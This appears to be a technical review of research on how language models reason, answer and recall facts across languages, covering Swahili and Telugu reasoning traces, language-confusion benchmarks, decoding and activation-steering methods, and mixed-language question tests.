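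In this experiment, reasoning in Swahili instead of English lowers the score by 48.8 points, from 53.6 to 4.8, and Loop-Retry recovers 30.4 of those points, or about 62%. In Telugu, it recovers less than one of the 45.6 points lost. Repetition may therefore explain more than half of the drop in Swahili and almost none of it in Telugu.

The Swahili estimate is rough. Loop-Retry allows more attempts than the other methods in the table and strengthens the repetition penalty with each new attempt. Penalizing words already used could push the model from Swahili into English, where it reasons much better, and Zhang and colleagues do not report the language of the retried traces. They also didn't try Loop-Retry on English traces, which might also have improved. On the other hand, Loop-Retry can't catch a loop that begins after the checkpoint.

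If most of the retried traces stayed in Swahili, the model can often complete its reasoning in that language, though not reliably, and the original score of nearly zero greatly understates its ability. The loops may still be a sign of weak Swahili, since a model that has trouble continuing a sentence may well repeat the previous one.

For Telugu, the token limit plausibly explains part of the result. Without intervention, the model wrote 1.772 million tokens in the two languages together. If that total covers each of the 250 problems once, the average is about 7,100 tokens, close to the limit of 8,192, so many traces must have reached the limit. Telugu usually needs more tokens than Swahili for the same content, so a trace that avoids loops could still be cut off before it reaches an answer. A run with a higher limit would test this.

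Zhang and colleagues also tried letting the model write a short plan in English and symbols, with the results left blank, before it reasoned in the other language. They combined this with retries and called the method Formula-Retry. It raised Swahili accuracy on Low problems from 45.6% to 87.2%, not far below the 92.8% for English reasoning. This suggests that on easy problems the model can do the arithmetic in Swahili and has more trouble deciding what to calculate. But on Medium problems, Formula-Retry reached only 18.4% accuracy, about half that of Loop-Retry.

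### Two studies of the same model

Kang and colleagues concluded that failures of understanding cause most of the gap between languages. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is incomplete, because accuracy can collapse even when the question is in English. Both groups tested Qwen3-4B on PolyMath, so their results are directly comparable. The first two columns below show how many points the model lost when the question was in Swahili and the trace was mostly or entirely in English. The third shows the loss when the question was in English and the trace was in Swahili.

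| PolyMath level | Swahili question (Kang and colleagues) | Swahili question (Zhang and colleagues) | Swahili trace (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 67.2 | 68.8 | 40.0 |
| Medium | 29.1 | 28.0 | 53.6 |
| High | 25.1 | 20.8 | 40.8 |

The studies agree closely on how much performance drops when the question is in Swahili. Their conclusions differ because only Zhang and colleagues measured the drop when the model reasons in Swahili. In the Shapley decomposition by Kang and colleagues, "reasoning" means reasoning in English.

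Even in the data from Zhang and colleagues, misreading the question causes more trouble at the Low level than reasoning in Swahili. Qwen3-4B solved 24.0% of the Low problems with Swahili questions whether it reasoned in English or in Swahili, so changing the trace to English didn't help when the model had misread the question. The language of the trace matters more on harder problems, which have fewer words to misread but take longer to solve, giving a Swahili trace more chances to go wrong.

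If a user asks a question in Swahili without specifying a reasoning language, the model will mostly reason in English, and the main obstacle is understanding the question. The conclusion of Kang and colleagues holds in this case, which is the usual one. If the model is required to reason in Swahili, its reasoning is likely to fail on anything beyond grade-school problems, even when it understands the question.

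The scores themselves are harder to compare than the losses, because the two groups set different token limits.

| PolyMath level | Token limit, Kang and colleagues | English accuracy | Token limit, Zhang and colleagues | English accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 32,768 | 96.5 | 4,096 | 92.8 |
| Medium | 32,768 | 74.7 | 8,192 | 53.6 |
| High | 32,768 | 53.9 | 16,384 | 41.6 |

The same model scored 21.1 points lower on Medium problems in English when it had a quarter of the tokens. The prompts also differed, but unfinished traces are the most likely reason. The token limit probably hurts Swahili traces more than English ones, because Swahili needs more tokens for the same content, so it may account for some of the 53.6-point loss. The limit can't explain the whole loss, because Loop-Retry greatly improved Swahili accuracy without raising it. The accuracy lost by asking the question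 in Swahili hardly changed between the two limits, which makes that estimate more trustworthy.

One experiment by Kang and colleagues fits either account. Accuracy fell when they ran Selective Translation with Spanish, Arabic, Thai or Telugu translations instead of English ones, and it fell more for lower-resource languages. They suggest the model misunderstood some of these translations. But a Telugu translation at the start of the trace might also have led the model to reason in Telugu, and results from Zhang and colleagues show that this can badly hurt performance.

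### Telling a model which language to think in

Users of a commercial model usually can't write the first words of its trace, but they can ask it to think in a certain language. In the paper that introduced the *PolyMath* benchmark, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested such instructions on two open reasoning models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, and a closed one, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They told each model to think in the language of the question, in English, or in whichever language it was best at.

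They scored the models on all four levels of the benchmark, including a Top level of olympiad and research problems, and gave harder problems more weight:

$$\text{score} = \frac{a_{\text{Low}} + 2a_{\text{Medium}} + 4a_{\text{High}} + 8a_{\text{Top}}}{15}$$

Here each $a$ is the accuracy at that level. The table shows averages over 18 languages, except in the last two rows, which leave out Malay.

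| | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, no language instruction | 45.9 | 47.0 | 33.5 |
| Score, told to use the question's language | 43.4 | 46.3 | 32.5 |
| Score, told to use English | 47.9 | 47.6 | 34.9 |
| Score, told to choose | 46.2 | 46.8 | 34.7 |
| Traces in the question's language, no instruction (%) | 37.3 | 35.6 | 41.4 |
| Traces in the question's language, told to use it (%) | 62.2 | 45.0 | 85.4 |

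English gave the best average for every model and the question's language the worst, but the differences are small. One reason is that the models often did not follow the instruction. When told to reason in Swahili on Swahili questions, DeepSeek-R1 did so in only 10.4% of its traces, so its nearly unchanged score (45.1 without the instruction and 43.8 with it) is weak evidence of how well it reasons in Swahili. The opening phrase used by Zhang and colleagues controlled the language much more reliably, but on different models.

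QwQ-32B followed the instruction more often, but its scores fell. On German questions, the share of its reasoning traces in German rose from 0.6% to 80.2%, and its score fell from 50.7 to 43.5. On Swahili questions, the share in Swahili rose from 1.8% to 55.2%, and its score fell from 40.0 to 28.0.

The instruction to use English helped QwQ-32B most on questions in languages that it would otherwise have reasoned in. Without the instruction, it wrote about 90% of its reasoning traces on Arabic, Japanese and Korean questions in the question's language. Telling it to use English raised its scores in these languages by 8 to 9.5 points. In Swahili, where it already reasoned mostly in English, its score fell slightly. DeepSeek-R1 also tended to reason in the question's language for Arabic, Japanese and Korean, but the same instruction raised its scores by only 1 to 3 points.

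Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell the least when it matched the user's language. Its average dropped by one point, while the share of its traces in the question's language doubled. The model still used Swahili in only 35.9% of its traces on Swahili questions, so this result applies mainly to languages with more training text.

These instructions applied to both the trace and the final answer, and the questions stayed in the user's language. Wang and colleagues therefore could not separate performance lost in reading from performance lost in reasoning, which the four-way design does.

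Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a similar trade-off in *When Models Reason in Your Language: Controlling Thinking Language Comes at the Cost of Accuracy*. A developer could avoid it by letting the model reason in English and translate only the answer, but then a student or auditor who reads only Swahili couldn't follow or check the reasoning. Such users might accept somewhat lower accuracy in exchange for reasoning they can read, but if accuracy fell from 53.6% to 2.0%, the reasoning would be too unreliable to be useful.

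The evidence for a fall that large comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Even among these, the drop shrinks in some languages as the models grow. With Bengali traces and English questions at the Medium level, Qwen3-4B scored 37.6 points below its English score and Qwen3-8B 19.2 points below. Between the same two models, the score with Swahili traces rose from 0.0% to 16.0%, but the score with Telugu traces rose only from 4.0% to 10.4%. The 32-billion-parameter model did no better overall, with 17.6% in Swahili and 8.0% in Telugu. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are more capable, but both date from early 2025, and neither reasoned in Swahili often enough to show how much it would lower their scores. None of these experiments made a leading model of 2026 reason in a low-resource language, so the size of the effect in current systems is unknown.

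## Giving the answer in the requested language

Zhang and colleagues also tested reasoning in English and using Swahili or Telugu only for the final response. On PolyMath's Medium problems, Qwen3-4B recovered most of its accuracy but usually didn't respond in the requested language.

| Condition | Swahili (%) | Telugu (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, reasoning and response in English | 53.6 | 53.6 |
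| Correct, reasoning in Swahili or Telugu | 4.8 | 8.0 |
| Correct, reasoning in English, response requested in Swahili or Telugu | 48.0 | 46.4 |
| Responses in the third condition that complied with the language request | 29.6 | 21.6 |

The third condition apparently also used English questions, since the same model solved only 25.6% of these problems when the questions were in Swahili and its reasoning was in English.

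### Correct answers in the wrong language

With 125 problems per language, 60 of the Swahili responses were correct and 37 complied with the language request. The number that did both can't be higher than 37, so the share is at most 29.6%. It could also be zero, because all 37 compliant responses might be among the 65 wrong ones. The totals leave these possibilities:

| | In Swahili | Not in Swahili | Total |
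|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 to 37 | 23 to 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | 0 to 37 | 28 to 65 | 65 |
| Total | 37 | 88 | 125 |

At least 23 of the 60 correct answers came in responses that failed the language check. If correctness and compliance were unrelated, about 18 responses (14.2%) would be both correct and compliant, but the two may well be related. A response cut off early by the token limit could be wrong and also fail the language check, which would raise the overlap. A response that is nearly all formulas could have the right number but too little Swahili for the software to recognise, which would lower it. Zhang and colleagues call their check strict but don't define it, so the 88 failures could include anything from a fully English response to a Swahili one with a few English words.

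The comparison with reasoning in Swahili is therefore less clear than it appears from the accuracy figures. English reasoning probably still gives Swahili speakers more answers that are both correct and readable, since Swahili reasoning was right only 4.8% of the time. In Telugu, if correctness and readability are unrelated, an estimated 10.0% of answers from English reasoning are both correct and readable, hardly better than the 8.0% for Telugu reasoning.

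Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model explained its answer in the requested language, because the final number is the same in either language. A joint score would count a response only if its answer is correct and its explanation is in the requested language. The language check should ignore formulas and names, and a bare number shouldn't pass when the user asked for an explanation. Publishing all four cells of the table above would also help, since a wrong answer in Swahili needs a different fix from a right answer in English. A Swahili speaker would still have to judge the quality of the Swahili, which the joint score doesn't measure.

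### The Language Confusion Benchmark

In *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024) at the AI company Cohere published a test of whether models reply in the expected language. Later studies have often used it. The test has two settings. In the same-language setting, which has 2,600 prompts, the user writes in Korean, for example, and expects a reply in Korean. In the cross-lingual setting, which has 4,500 prompts, the user writes in English and requests a reply in one of 14 other languages.

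Suppose a user asks in English for three lines in Russian on how to make tea: boil the water, put a tea bag in the cup, and take it out after three minutes. Here are three possible responses.

| Line | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Сначала вскипятите воду в чайнике. | Сначала вскипятите воду в чайнике. | Сначала вскипятите воду в чайнике. |
| 2 | Затем положите в чашку пакетик чая. | Затем положите в чашку пакетик чая. | Затем положите в чашку пакетик чая. |
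| 3 | Подождите три минуты и выньте пакетик. | Wait three minutes and remove the bag. | Подождите три minutes и выньте пакетик. |

For the line-level pass rate (LPR), software identifies the language of each line of more than four words, and a response fails if any of these lines is in the wrong language. Response B fails, but Response C should pass because its third line is still mostly Russian.

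$$\text{LPR} = \frac{\text{responses with no wrong-language line}}{\text{all responses}} = \frac{2}{3}$$

The word-level pass rate (WPR) covers only the responses that passed the first check. For responses in Russian and five other languages with non-Latin scripts, the software looks for words from an English dictionary. Response A passes, but response C fails because it contains the English word "minutes".

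$$\text{WPR} = \frac{\text{responses with no wrong-language line or word}}{\text{responses with no wrong-language line}} = \frac{1}{2}$$

Multiplying the two rates gives the share of responses entirely in Russian, which here is one in three. The word-level rate can be very misleading on its own. A model that gave 99 replies in English and one in Russian could still have a word-level rate of 100%.

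For languages written in Latin script, the word-level check finds only characters from other scripts, so it would miss all four English words in *Elle achète deux new cans avec tout son birthday money*. Both rates also treat one stray word the same as ten. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Easily Confused*, propose a graded measure based on the proportions of the languages in the output. It correlates strongly with the line-level rate in the cross-lingual setting (−0.87) but less with the word-level rate (−0.47). The correlations are negative because a higher value of the measure means more confusion.

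The table gives average line-level pass rates for some of the models Marchisio and colleagues tested.

| Model | Same-language (%) | Cross-lingual (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 46.0 | 30.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 99.0 | 81.4 |
| Command R | 98.6 | 68.1 |
| Command R+ (August 2024) | 99.3 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4o | 98.9 | 92.4 |

By 2024 the better models nearly always replied in the user's own language, but they were less reliable when the user requested a different one, especially in complex prompts. GPT-4o replied in the requested language 97.4% of the time on one set of simple prompts and 82.1% on a set of complex ones. Command R did so about 85% of the time when the language request stood on its own ("Reply in Turkish") and 69% when it was part of the task ("Write an essay in Korean"). Prompt length had no clear effect.

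These scores are weak evidence about maths answers in Swahili or Telugu. The benchmark includes neither language, and it excludes maths and questions that could be answered in one word, because language detectors are unreliable on short text.

### Scoring the trace and the answer separately

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *MMATH*, measured the languages of the reasoning trace and the answer separately. Their benchmark has 374 maths problems, many at competition level, in ten languages including Arabic, Korean and Thai. They assume that users want an answer in the language of their question, so the difficulty for a model is returning to that language after reasoning in English.

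QwQ-32B answered in the question's language 58.9% of the time and reasoned in it 57.5% of the time, which suggests that the model tends to answer in the language it reasoned in. Luo and colleagues tried to change this with an instruction to think in English and answer in the user's language. They also tried starting the reasoning trace with the question restated in the user's language.

They then trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, on 3,000 maths problems with reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. One version of the training data was entirely in English. For the other two, they translated the problems and answers so that each of the ten languages had 300 examples. They also translated the traces in one of these versions and left them in English in the other.

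The last column below gives the possible range for the share of answers that are both correct and in the user's language. It is calculated as in the Swahili example and is not from the paper. The ranges are approximate because the accuracy figures weight each source of problems equally and the language figures may not.

| Model and method | Correct (%) | Trace in question's language (%) | Answer in question's language (%) | Both correct and in question's language (%) |
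|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 74.7 | 57.5 | 58.9 | 33.6 to 58.9 |
| QwQ-32B, told to think in English | 75.3 | 36.0 | 68.3 | 43.6 to 68.3 |
| QwQ-32B, question restated in trace | 72.3 | 99.9 | 97.9 | 70.2 to 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, before training | 29.4 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 28.9 to 29.4 |
| Trained on English only | 62.4 | 57.7 | 59.2 | 21.6 to 59.2 |
| Trained on translated traces | 61.5 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 61.2 to 61.5 |
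| Trained on English traces, translated answers | 66.7 | 10.0 | 97.6 | 64.3 to 66.7 |

QwQ-32B with no special instruction is eight points more accurate than the model trained on English traces. But the trained model would rank higher on a joint score, because at least 64.3% of its answers are both correct and in the requested language, compared with at most 58.9% of QwQ-32B's.

Training on English traces worked as Luo and colleagues intended. The model seems to have reasoned in English almost every time, since a tenth of the questions were in English and would account for the 10.0% by themselves. Its accuracy was 5.3 points higher than with training on translated traces, but its language consistency was about two points lower. The accuracy gain was largest in Korean, from 52.9% to 67.9%.

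Restating the question worked even better for QwQ-32B, but it lowered accuracy by 2.4 points. The same method lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's accuracy by 9.4 points, from 67.0% to 57.6%. It moves the whole trace into the user's language, so the loss depends on how well the model reasons in that language. These figures don't measure whether the explanations were clear or agreed with the traces.

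### Examples in the prompt and in training

Developers can also put examples of the desired behaviour in the prompt. Marchisio and colleagues tried this with the base version of Command R, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Its cross-lingual line-level pass rate was 1.1%. A question-and-answer template raised this to 20.9%, one example to 90.7% and five examples to 95.0%.

For the finished chat model, adding one example raised the cross-lingual rate from 68.1% to 82.9% but lowered the same-language rate from 98.6% to 68.3%. The examples were in a different language from the one the model had to use, which may have led it to answer in the wrong language when the user's own language was the only cue. Developers would do better to add such an example only when the user has explicitly asked for another language.

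In *When English Isn't the Best Teacher*, Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026) varied the language of the four examples in each prompt and ran the benchmark on six models of at most 4 billion parameters. The models had more trouble answering in languages with non-Latin scripts. But when the examples and the requested answer were in different languages, examples in non-Latin scripts caused less confusion than examples in Latin script. Confusion was not strongly related to the similarity between the example and answer languages or to the amount of training text available.

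This finding is hard to turn into advice because Philippy and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.63 between how much confusion a language causes when the examples are written in it and how much occurs when it is the answer language. The correlation seems to conflict with the finding, because it suggests that the languages models have trouble answering in also make worse examples. Both could be true if the correlation comes mainly from differences among languages with the same type of script, but that would need checking.

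Training on examples has a longer-lasting effect. When Marchisio and colleagues trained the base model on English instructions only, its same-language line-level rate fell from 86.2% to 77.8%. With 10% of the training data in other languages, the rate rose to 98.3%. In the cross-lingual setting, the rates after the two kinds of training were almost identical (78.3% and 78.2%), perhaps because the instructions there are in English.

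A further round of multilingual preference tuning, which trains a model towards the responses that raters prefer, increased the cross-lingual rate to 89.4%. But the model also produced more stray words, which lowered the word-level rate from 90.0% to 86.9%.

### Decoding settings

Language models usually choose each token at random, in proportion to its probability, and developers can adjust how random the choice is. Suppose a model writing in Russian gives one Russian token a probability of 60%, an English token 30% and another Russian token 10%. Lowering the temperature setting from 1 to 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them to 78%, 20% and 2%, so the English token becomes less likely. At a temperature of 0, the model always takes the most likely token. Another setting, the nucleus size, drops the least likely tokens. A nucleus size of 0.5 would leave only the first token.

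Marchisio and colleagues found that in the same-language setting, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raised Command R's word-level pass rate from 86.5% to 97.2%, and its pass rate in Chinese from 74.7% to 95.9%. Reducing the nucleus size from 0.75 to 0.1 at a low temperature added only about one percentage point. These changes require no extra computation, but they make a model's writing less varied, which the pass rates don't measure.

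Neither setting had much effect on the cross-lingual line-level rate, which stayed between 64.0% and 68.2%. Beam search extends several candidate responses at once and keeps the most probable. Going from one candidate to ten lowered the rate from 74.1% to 68.4%, although it slightly reduced stray words. The best beam search result, which used a single candidate, beat the best from sampling, and Marchisio and colleagues suggest on that basis that beam search may still help. With one candidate, however, beam search always takes the top token, as does sampling at a temperature of 0, so something else in the set-up must explain the difference.

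*Language Confusion Gate* (2025) helps explain why a lower temperature isn't enough. The study used text chosen to trigger confusion in Qwen3-8B. At the points where a token in the wrong language was among the candidates, it was the top choice 56.7% of the time. If the English token in the example above had the 60%, lowering the temperature would raise its chance to 78%. But a token in the right language was among the top three 99.3% of the time, so the paper proposes blocking tokens from the unwanted languages and letting the model choose from the rest. This should work well for keeping English out of Russian. It would be harder in Swahili, which uses the same letters as English and so shares many tokens with it.

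### Shifting internal activations

A more direct method is to change the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. In *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Lopo, Habibi and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model.

They first ran sentences in many languages through the model and recorded the activations in a middle layer. A statistical method then found the directions in which the languages differ most. Averaging the activations for each language along these directions gave a vector for that language. To move from English to Indonesian, they subtracted the English vector, added the Indonesian one, and applied the difference as the model ran:

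$$h' = h + \alpha\,(v_{\text{Indonesian}} - v_{\text{English}})$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $h'$ the new one and $\alpha$ the strength of the shift. The method leaves the model's weights unchanged. It worked best when applied to both the prompt and the response, with $\alpha = 0.5$. The table gives cross-lingual pass rates on the Language Confusion Benchmark.

| Model and method | Line-level (%) | Word-level (%) |
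|---|---|---|
| Base model | 19.8 | 73.5 |
| Base model, five examples in the prompt | 50.6 | 76.2 |
| Base model, shifted activations | 85.1 | 77.2 |
| Chat model | 57.7 | 79.5 |
| Chat model, five examples in the prompt | 58.8 | 75.3 |
| Chat model, shifted activations | 85.3 | 80.6 |

The line-level gains are large, but a response can pass the language check and still be useless. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks in Indonesian for an email to a lawyer about an undeserved red-light ticket. The shifted model replies in English, as intended, but writes an outline for a speech about two candidates.

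Lopo and colleagues argue that the shift preserves meaning. They compared word overlap with reference answers and found no loss on average, but the scores for Thai, Turkish and Japanese are identical (15.97), which looks like a copying error. They also had native speakers rate 30 responses per language from 1 to 5.

| Response | Naturalness | Relevance | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian, from an Indonesian prompt | 1.83 | 1.50 | 1.70 |
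| Indonesian, from an English prompt with the shift | 2.77 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| Thai, from a Thai prompt | 1.70 | 1.33 | 1.13 |
| Thai, from an English prompt with the shift | 1.10 | 1.07 | 1.07 |

The shifted responses were better than the ordinary ones in Indonesian and worse in Thai, where they scored close to the minimum. This experiment used a shift twice as strong as the one that produced the pass rates, so the milder shift may do less damage. The model was also so weak that its responses had little quality to lose, and a larger model would be a better test of how much the shift lowers quality. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) tests a related method in 18 languages and reports that it reduces language confusion without lowering task performance, unlike earlier methods of this kind.

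## Using facts learned or supplied in another language

Most of the maths problems in the earlier experiments contain everything a model needs to solve them. Other questions depend on a fact that the model has to remember from its training or find in the prompt. A model that learned a fact from English text may be unable to recall it when asked in Chinese, or it may have all the facts and draw the wrong inference from them. The wrong answer looks the same in both cases, so researchers have to vary what they give the model to find out which one happened.

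### Taking the facts out of the question

In *Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate recall from inference in four models with about 7 billion parameters, including Llama 2 and Mistral. They trained each model on a task in English and tested it on the same task in nine other languages.

One task, StrategyQA, consists of yes-or-no questions, such as whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar. In one version, the prompt contained only the question. In others, it also included some or all of the relevant facts, such as that Genghis Khan had sixteen children and Caesar three, so the model had fewer facts to recall from training.

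Hu and colleagues also built tasks that need no outside facts. The model had to add 11 and 645, swap and delete words in a list, or conclude from "Alex is Aurora Vale" and "Everything that is Aurora Vale is Omicron Delta" that Alex is Omicron Delta. Ordinary word problems are less suitable because they can unexpectedly depend on outside facts. One English problem is to find the total number of tree frogs, poison frogs and wood frogs. The French word for a tree frog is *rainette*, so solving the problem in French requires knowing that a *rainette* is a frog.

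Their transfer ratio measures how many of the questions a model gets right in English it also gets right in another language, with a correction for guessing:

$$\text{XLTR} = \frac{\dfrac{|C_s \cap C_t|}{|C_s|} - A_r}{1 - A_r}$$

Here $C_s$ is the set of questions answered correctly in the training language, $C_t$ is the set answered correctly in the test language, and $A_r$ is the accuracy of random guessing. If a model gets 400 four-option questions right in English and 370 of those right in German, the ratio is (0.925 − 0.25)/0.75, or 90%.

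On the tasks that need no facts, the ratio often exceeded 90% in seven of the nine languages. Results were weakest in languages where the models had low proficiency, such as Hebrew and Arabic for Llama 2. Versions of Mistral with further training in Hebrew reached over 95% in that language. On StrategyQA, every model had a higher ratio when given all the facts than when given none, and Llama 2's ratio rose with the number of facts.

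Some of the difference on StrategyQA could come from the formula, which corrects for lucky guesses in the test language but not in English. Suppose a model knows the answers to 40 of 100 yes-or-no questions and guesses the rest, getting about 70 right in English. If it knows the same 40 answers in German and guesses the rest again, it gets about 55 of those 70 right, which the formula corrects to a ratio of 57%. If supplying the facts lets it work out 80 answers in both languages, the ratio rises to 89%. Both ratios are below 100% even though the model can answer the same questions without guessing in both languages. The size of the distortion depends on how often the models guessed, but the ratio probably understates how well knowledge transfers.

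Hu and colleagues also compared which neurons (individual units in the network) were active when Llama 2 read the same question in different languages. They measured overlap by dividing the number of neurons active in every language by the average number active per language. If a question activates 100 neurons in English and 80 in German, with 45 in common, the overlap is 45/90, or 50%. Overlap was higher on the tasks without facts than on factual questions, especially in the middle layers. They suggest that a model reasons with shared neurons but stores facts separately for each language.

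The two kinds of question also differed in form, which weakens this comparison. Every question without facts ended with the same request to choose an option, and the answer was a letter in any language. The factual questions had no common ending, and many called for a name or a number. The researchers measured activity at the last token of the question, when the model is preparing its reply, so some of the extra overlap may come from the similar replies. Other kinds of evidence are needed to show what the network shares between languages.

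### Mixing the languages of a multiple-choice question

A model that answers a question correctly in French may have learned the fact from French text, so its score doesn't show whether knowledge crosses between languages. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models*, therefore mixed languages within a single item. They used MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, and translated different parts of each question into French, German, Spanish or Italian. A simple item would look like this in each condition:

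| Condition | Question | Correct option | Wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Which organ pumps blood? | heart | liver, lung, kidney |
| Full translation | Quel organe pompe le sang ? | cœur | foie, poumon, rein |
| Question only | Quel organe pompe le sang ? | heart | liver, lung, kidney |
| All options | Which organ pumps blood? | cœur | foie, poumon, rein |
| Question and correct option | Quel organe pompe le sang ? | cœur | liver, lung, kidney |
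| Correct option only | Which organ pumps blood? | cœur | liver, lung, kidney |
| One wrong option | Which organ pumps blood? | heart | foie, lung, kidney |
| Five languages | Welches Organ pumpt Blut? | corazón | liver, poumon, rene |

Accuracy fell by 9 to 13 points when the question and its four options were in five different languages.

| Model | English (%) | Five languages (%) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
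| Llama 2 7B | 41.5 | 32.2 | 9.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 52.1 | 42.0 | 10.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.2 | 47.9 | 12.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.5 | 48.6 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4 | 81.8 | 68.6 | 13.2 |

Chua and colleagues attribute the drop to a "crosslingual knowledge barrier", meaning that models have trouble using what they learned in one language to answer in another. But the lowest scores came from translating only the correct option, and translating one wrong option raised accuracy above the English level. The models seem to avoid an option in a different language from the rest. A model that guessed at random among the other three options would score 0% when the translated option is correct and 33% when it is wrong, compared with 25% for guessing among all four.

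Translating all the options is a better test of whether a model can connect an English question with a French answer, because no option stands out. Models did better in this condition than when the whole item was in French. If they had serious trouble connecting the two languages, they should have done worse. Much of the loss when only the correct option is translated therefore probably comes from models avoiding the option in a different language.

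It's less clear what the models are avoiding. When Chua and colleagues translated both the question and the correct option, accuracy still fell noticeably, so the models weren't simply choosing the option that matched the question's language. They could be avoiding languages other than English or whichever option looks unusual. A French item with a single English option would separate these explanations. The five-language condition may have the same problem, since one option is usually in English and a model that favours it will usually be wrong. Reporting accuracy separately for items where the English option is correct would show how much this affects the results.

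Telling the models that the languages might be mixed didn't help. Five worked examples in mixed languages raised GPT-4's score on the mixed questions from 68.6% to 77.7%, while five English examples raised it to 73.6%. GPT-4 scored 81.8% on the English questions, but only without examples, so these results don't show whether examples narrow the gap between mixed and English questions. Llama 3 8B was tested with and without examples on both. Examples raised its score by three points on the mixed questions and four and a half on the English ones, so the gap grew slightly, from 11.9 points to 13.4.

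Another experiment comes closer to testing recall directly. Chua and colleagues trained models on English questions and answers about 200 invented authors, who could not have appeared in the models' earlier training data, and then asked about them in English and other languages. The models scored highest in English. However, the researchers compared each reply with an English answer, because the models tended to reply in English after the training, so a correct reply in French could lose marks. A multiple-choice quiz about Harry Potter avoids this problem, and models trained on English texts about the series also scored highest in English. But even before that training, the models may have been able to answer more questions about Harry Potter in some languages than in others.

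Training on text that switches languages helped somewhat. Llama 3 8B's score on the five-language questions rose from 51.0% to 54.5% after training on Wikipedia articles with short chunks translated into random languages. Both tests used English examples in the prompt, and the model's English score hardly changed. Similar training improved scores on the Harry Potter quiz even though the articles didn't mention its characters or spells. This suggests that the model already contained some of the missing facts and had trouble retrieving them. But English quiz scores also rose, so the training may have improved more than transfer between languages.

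### Two documents in different languages

When the prompt supplies the facts, a model doesn't need to recall them, but it still has to find and combine them. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (Meng, Mohammed and Monz, 2026) tests models on questions that need two documents. One asks what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. One document names Shirley Temple as the actress, and the other lists her positions, including Chief of Protocol.

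The researchers took two English collections and removed questions that the models could answer without all the documents, leaving 803 questions that need two documents, 327 that need three and 182 that need four. GPT-4o mini translated them into French, Russian, Arabic and Chinese. The researchers scored answers with F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer. If the reference is "Chief of Protocol" and the model writes only "Chief", every word it wrote is correct, but it is missing two of the reference's three words, so F1 is 50%.

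The table shows average F1 on the two-document questions for all five question languages.

| Model | Both documents in the question's language | Only the linking document differs | Only the answer document differs | Both differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.9 | 45.2 | 42.1 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.4 | 39.9 | 31.7 | 30.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.3 | 31.1 | 24.3 | 23.3 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 43.3 | 42.5 | 29.9 | 27.4 |

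Changing the linking document's language lowers F1 by an average of 0.8 points, while changing the answer document's language lowers it by 8.5. The model needs both documents, but it only has to recognise Shirley Temple's name in the linking document. It has to find the answer in the other document and write it in the question's language, which it can do by copying the words if the document is already in that language.

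Meng and colleagues nevertheless conclude that most of the loss comes from reasoning rather than from translating the answer. They had Claude Opus 4.6 classify 2,500 of Gemma's answers, and the most common errors were wrong facts and imprecise answers. Answers in the wrong language became more frequent with mixed documents when the question was in Arabic, Chinese or Russian, but they remained a smaller problem. But a model can also get a fact wrong by misreading a document, so the classification doesn't show that the reasoning failed. It also covers only Gemma, the model with the smallest loss. Aya's score on English questions fell from 60.1 to 25.3 when the answer document was in another language, and the classification doesn't show whether Aya misunderstood the documents or copied its answers without translating them.

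The scoring may also distort some results. On Chinese questions, Gemma scored 32.3 when both documents were in Chinese and 40.3 when neither was. It's hard to see why foreign documents would be easier to use. Part of the gap may arise because Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, which makes word overlap difficult to measure.

For English questions, the loss from mixing languages grew with the number of documents. Gemma lost 5.3 points with two documents, 5.6 with three and 9.6 with four.

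To test the steps separately, Meng and colleagues also asked Gemma who played Corliss Archer and what position Shirley Temple held. They counted how often Gemma answered the full question correctly but couldn't identify the actress, and how often it answered both parts correctly but got the full question wrong.

| | English | French | Russian | Arabic | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the link, share of right answers, one language (%) | 7 | 19 | 12 | 10 | 16 |
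| Missed the link, share of right answers, mixed (%) | 12 | 23 | 15 | 25 | 33 |
| Both parts right, share of wrong answers, one language (%) | 14 | 16 | 3 | 17 | 18 |
| Both parts right, share of wrong answers, mixed (%) | 11 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 8 |

The last two rows are the most direct evidence about combining facts. When Gemma answered wrongly with mixed documents, it had usually failed on at least one of the separate parts. It had both parts right in only 5% to 11% of these cases. That share was higher in every language except Russian when everything was in one language, so mixing languages doesn't seem to make failures to combine correct parts more common. Where Gemma had both parts right, giving it the smaller questions one after another raised average F1 from 7.2 to 39.8. The researchers supplied those questions, so this is an estimate of what good guidance could achieve.

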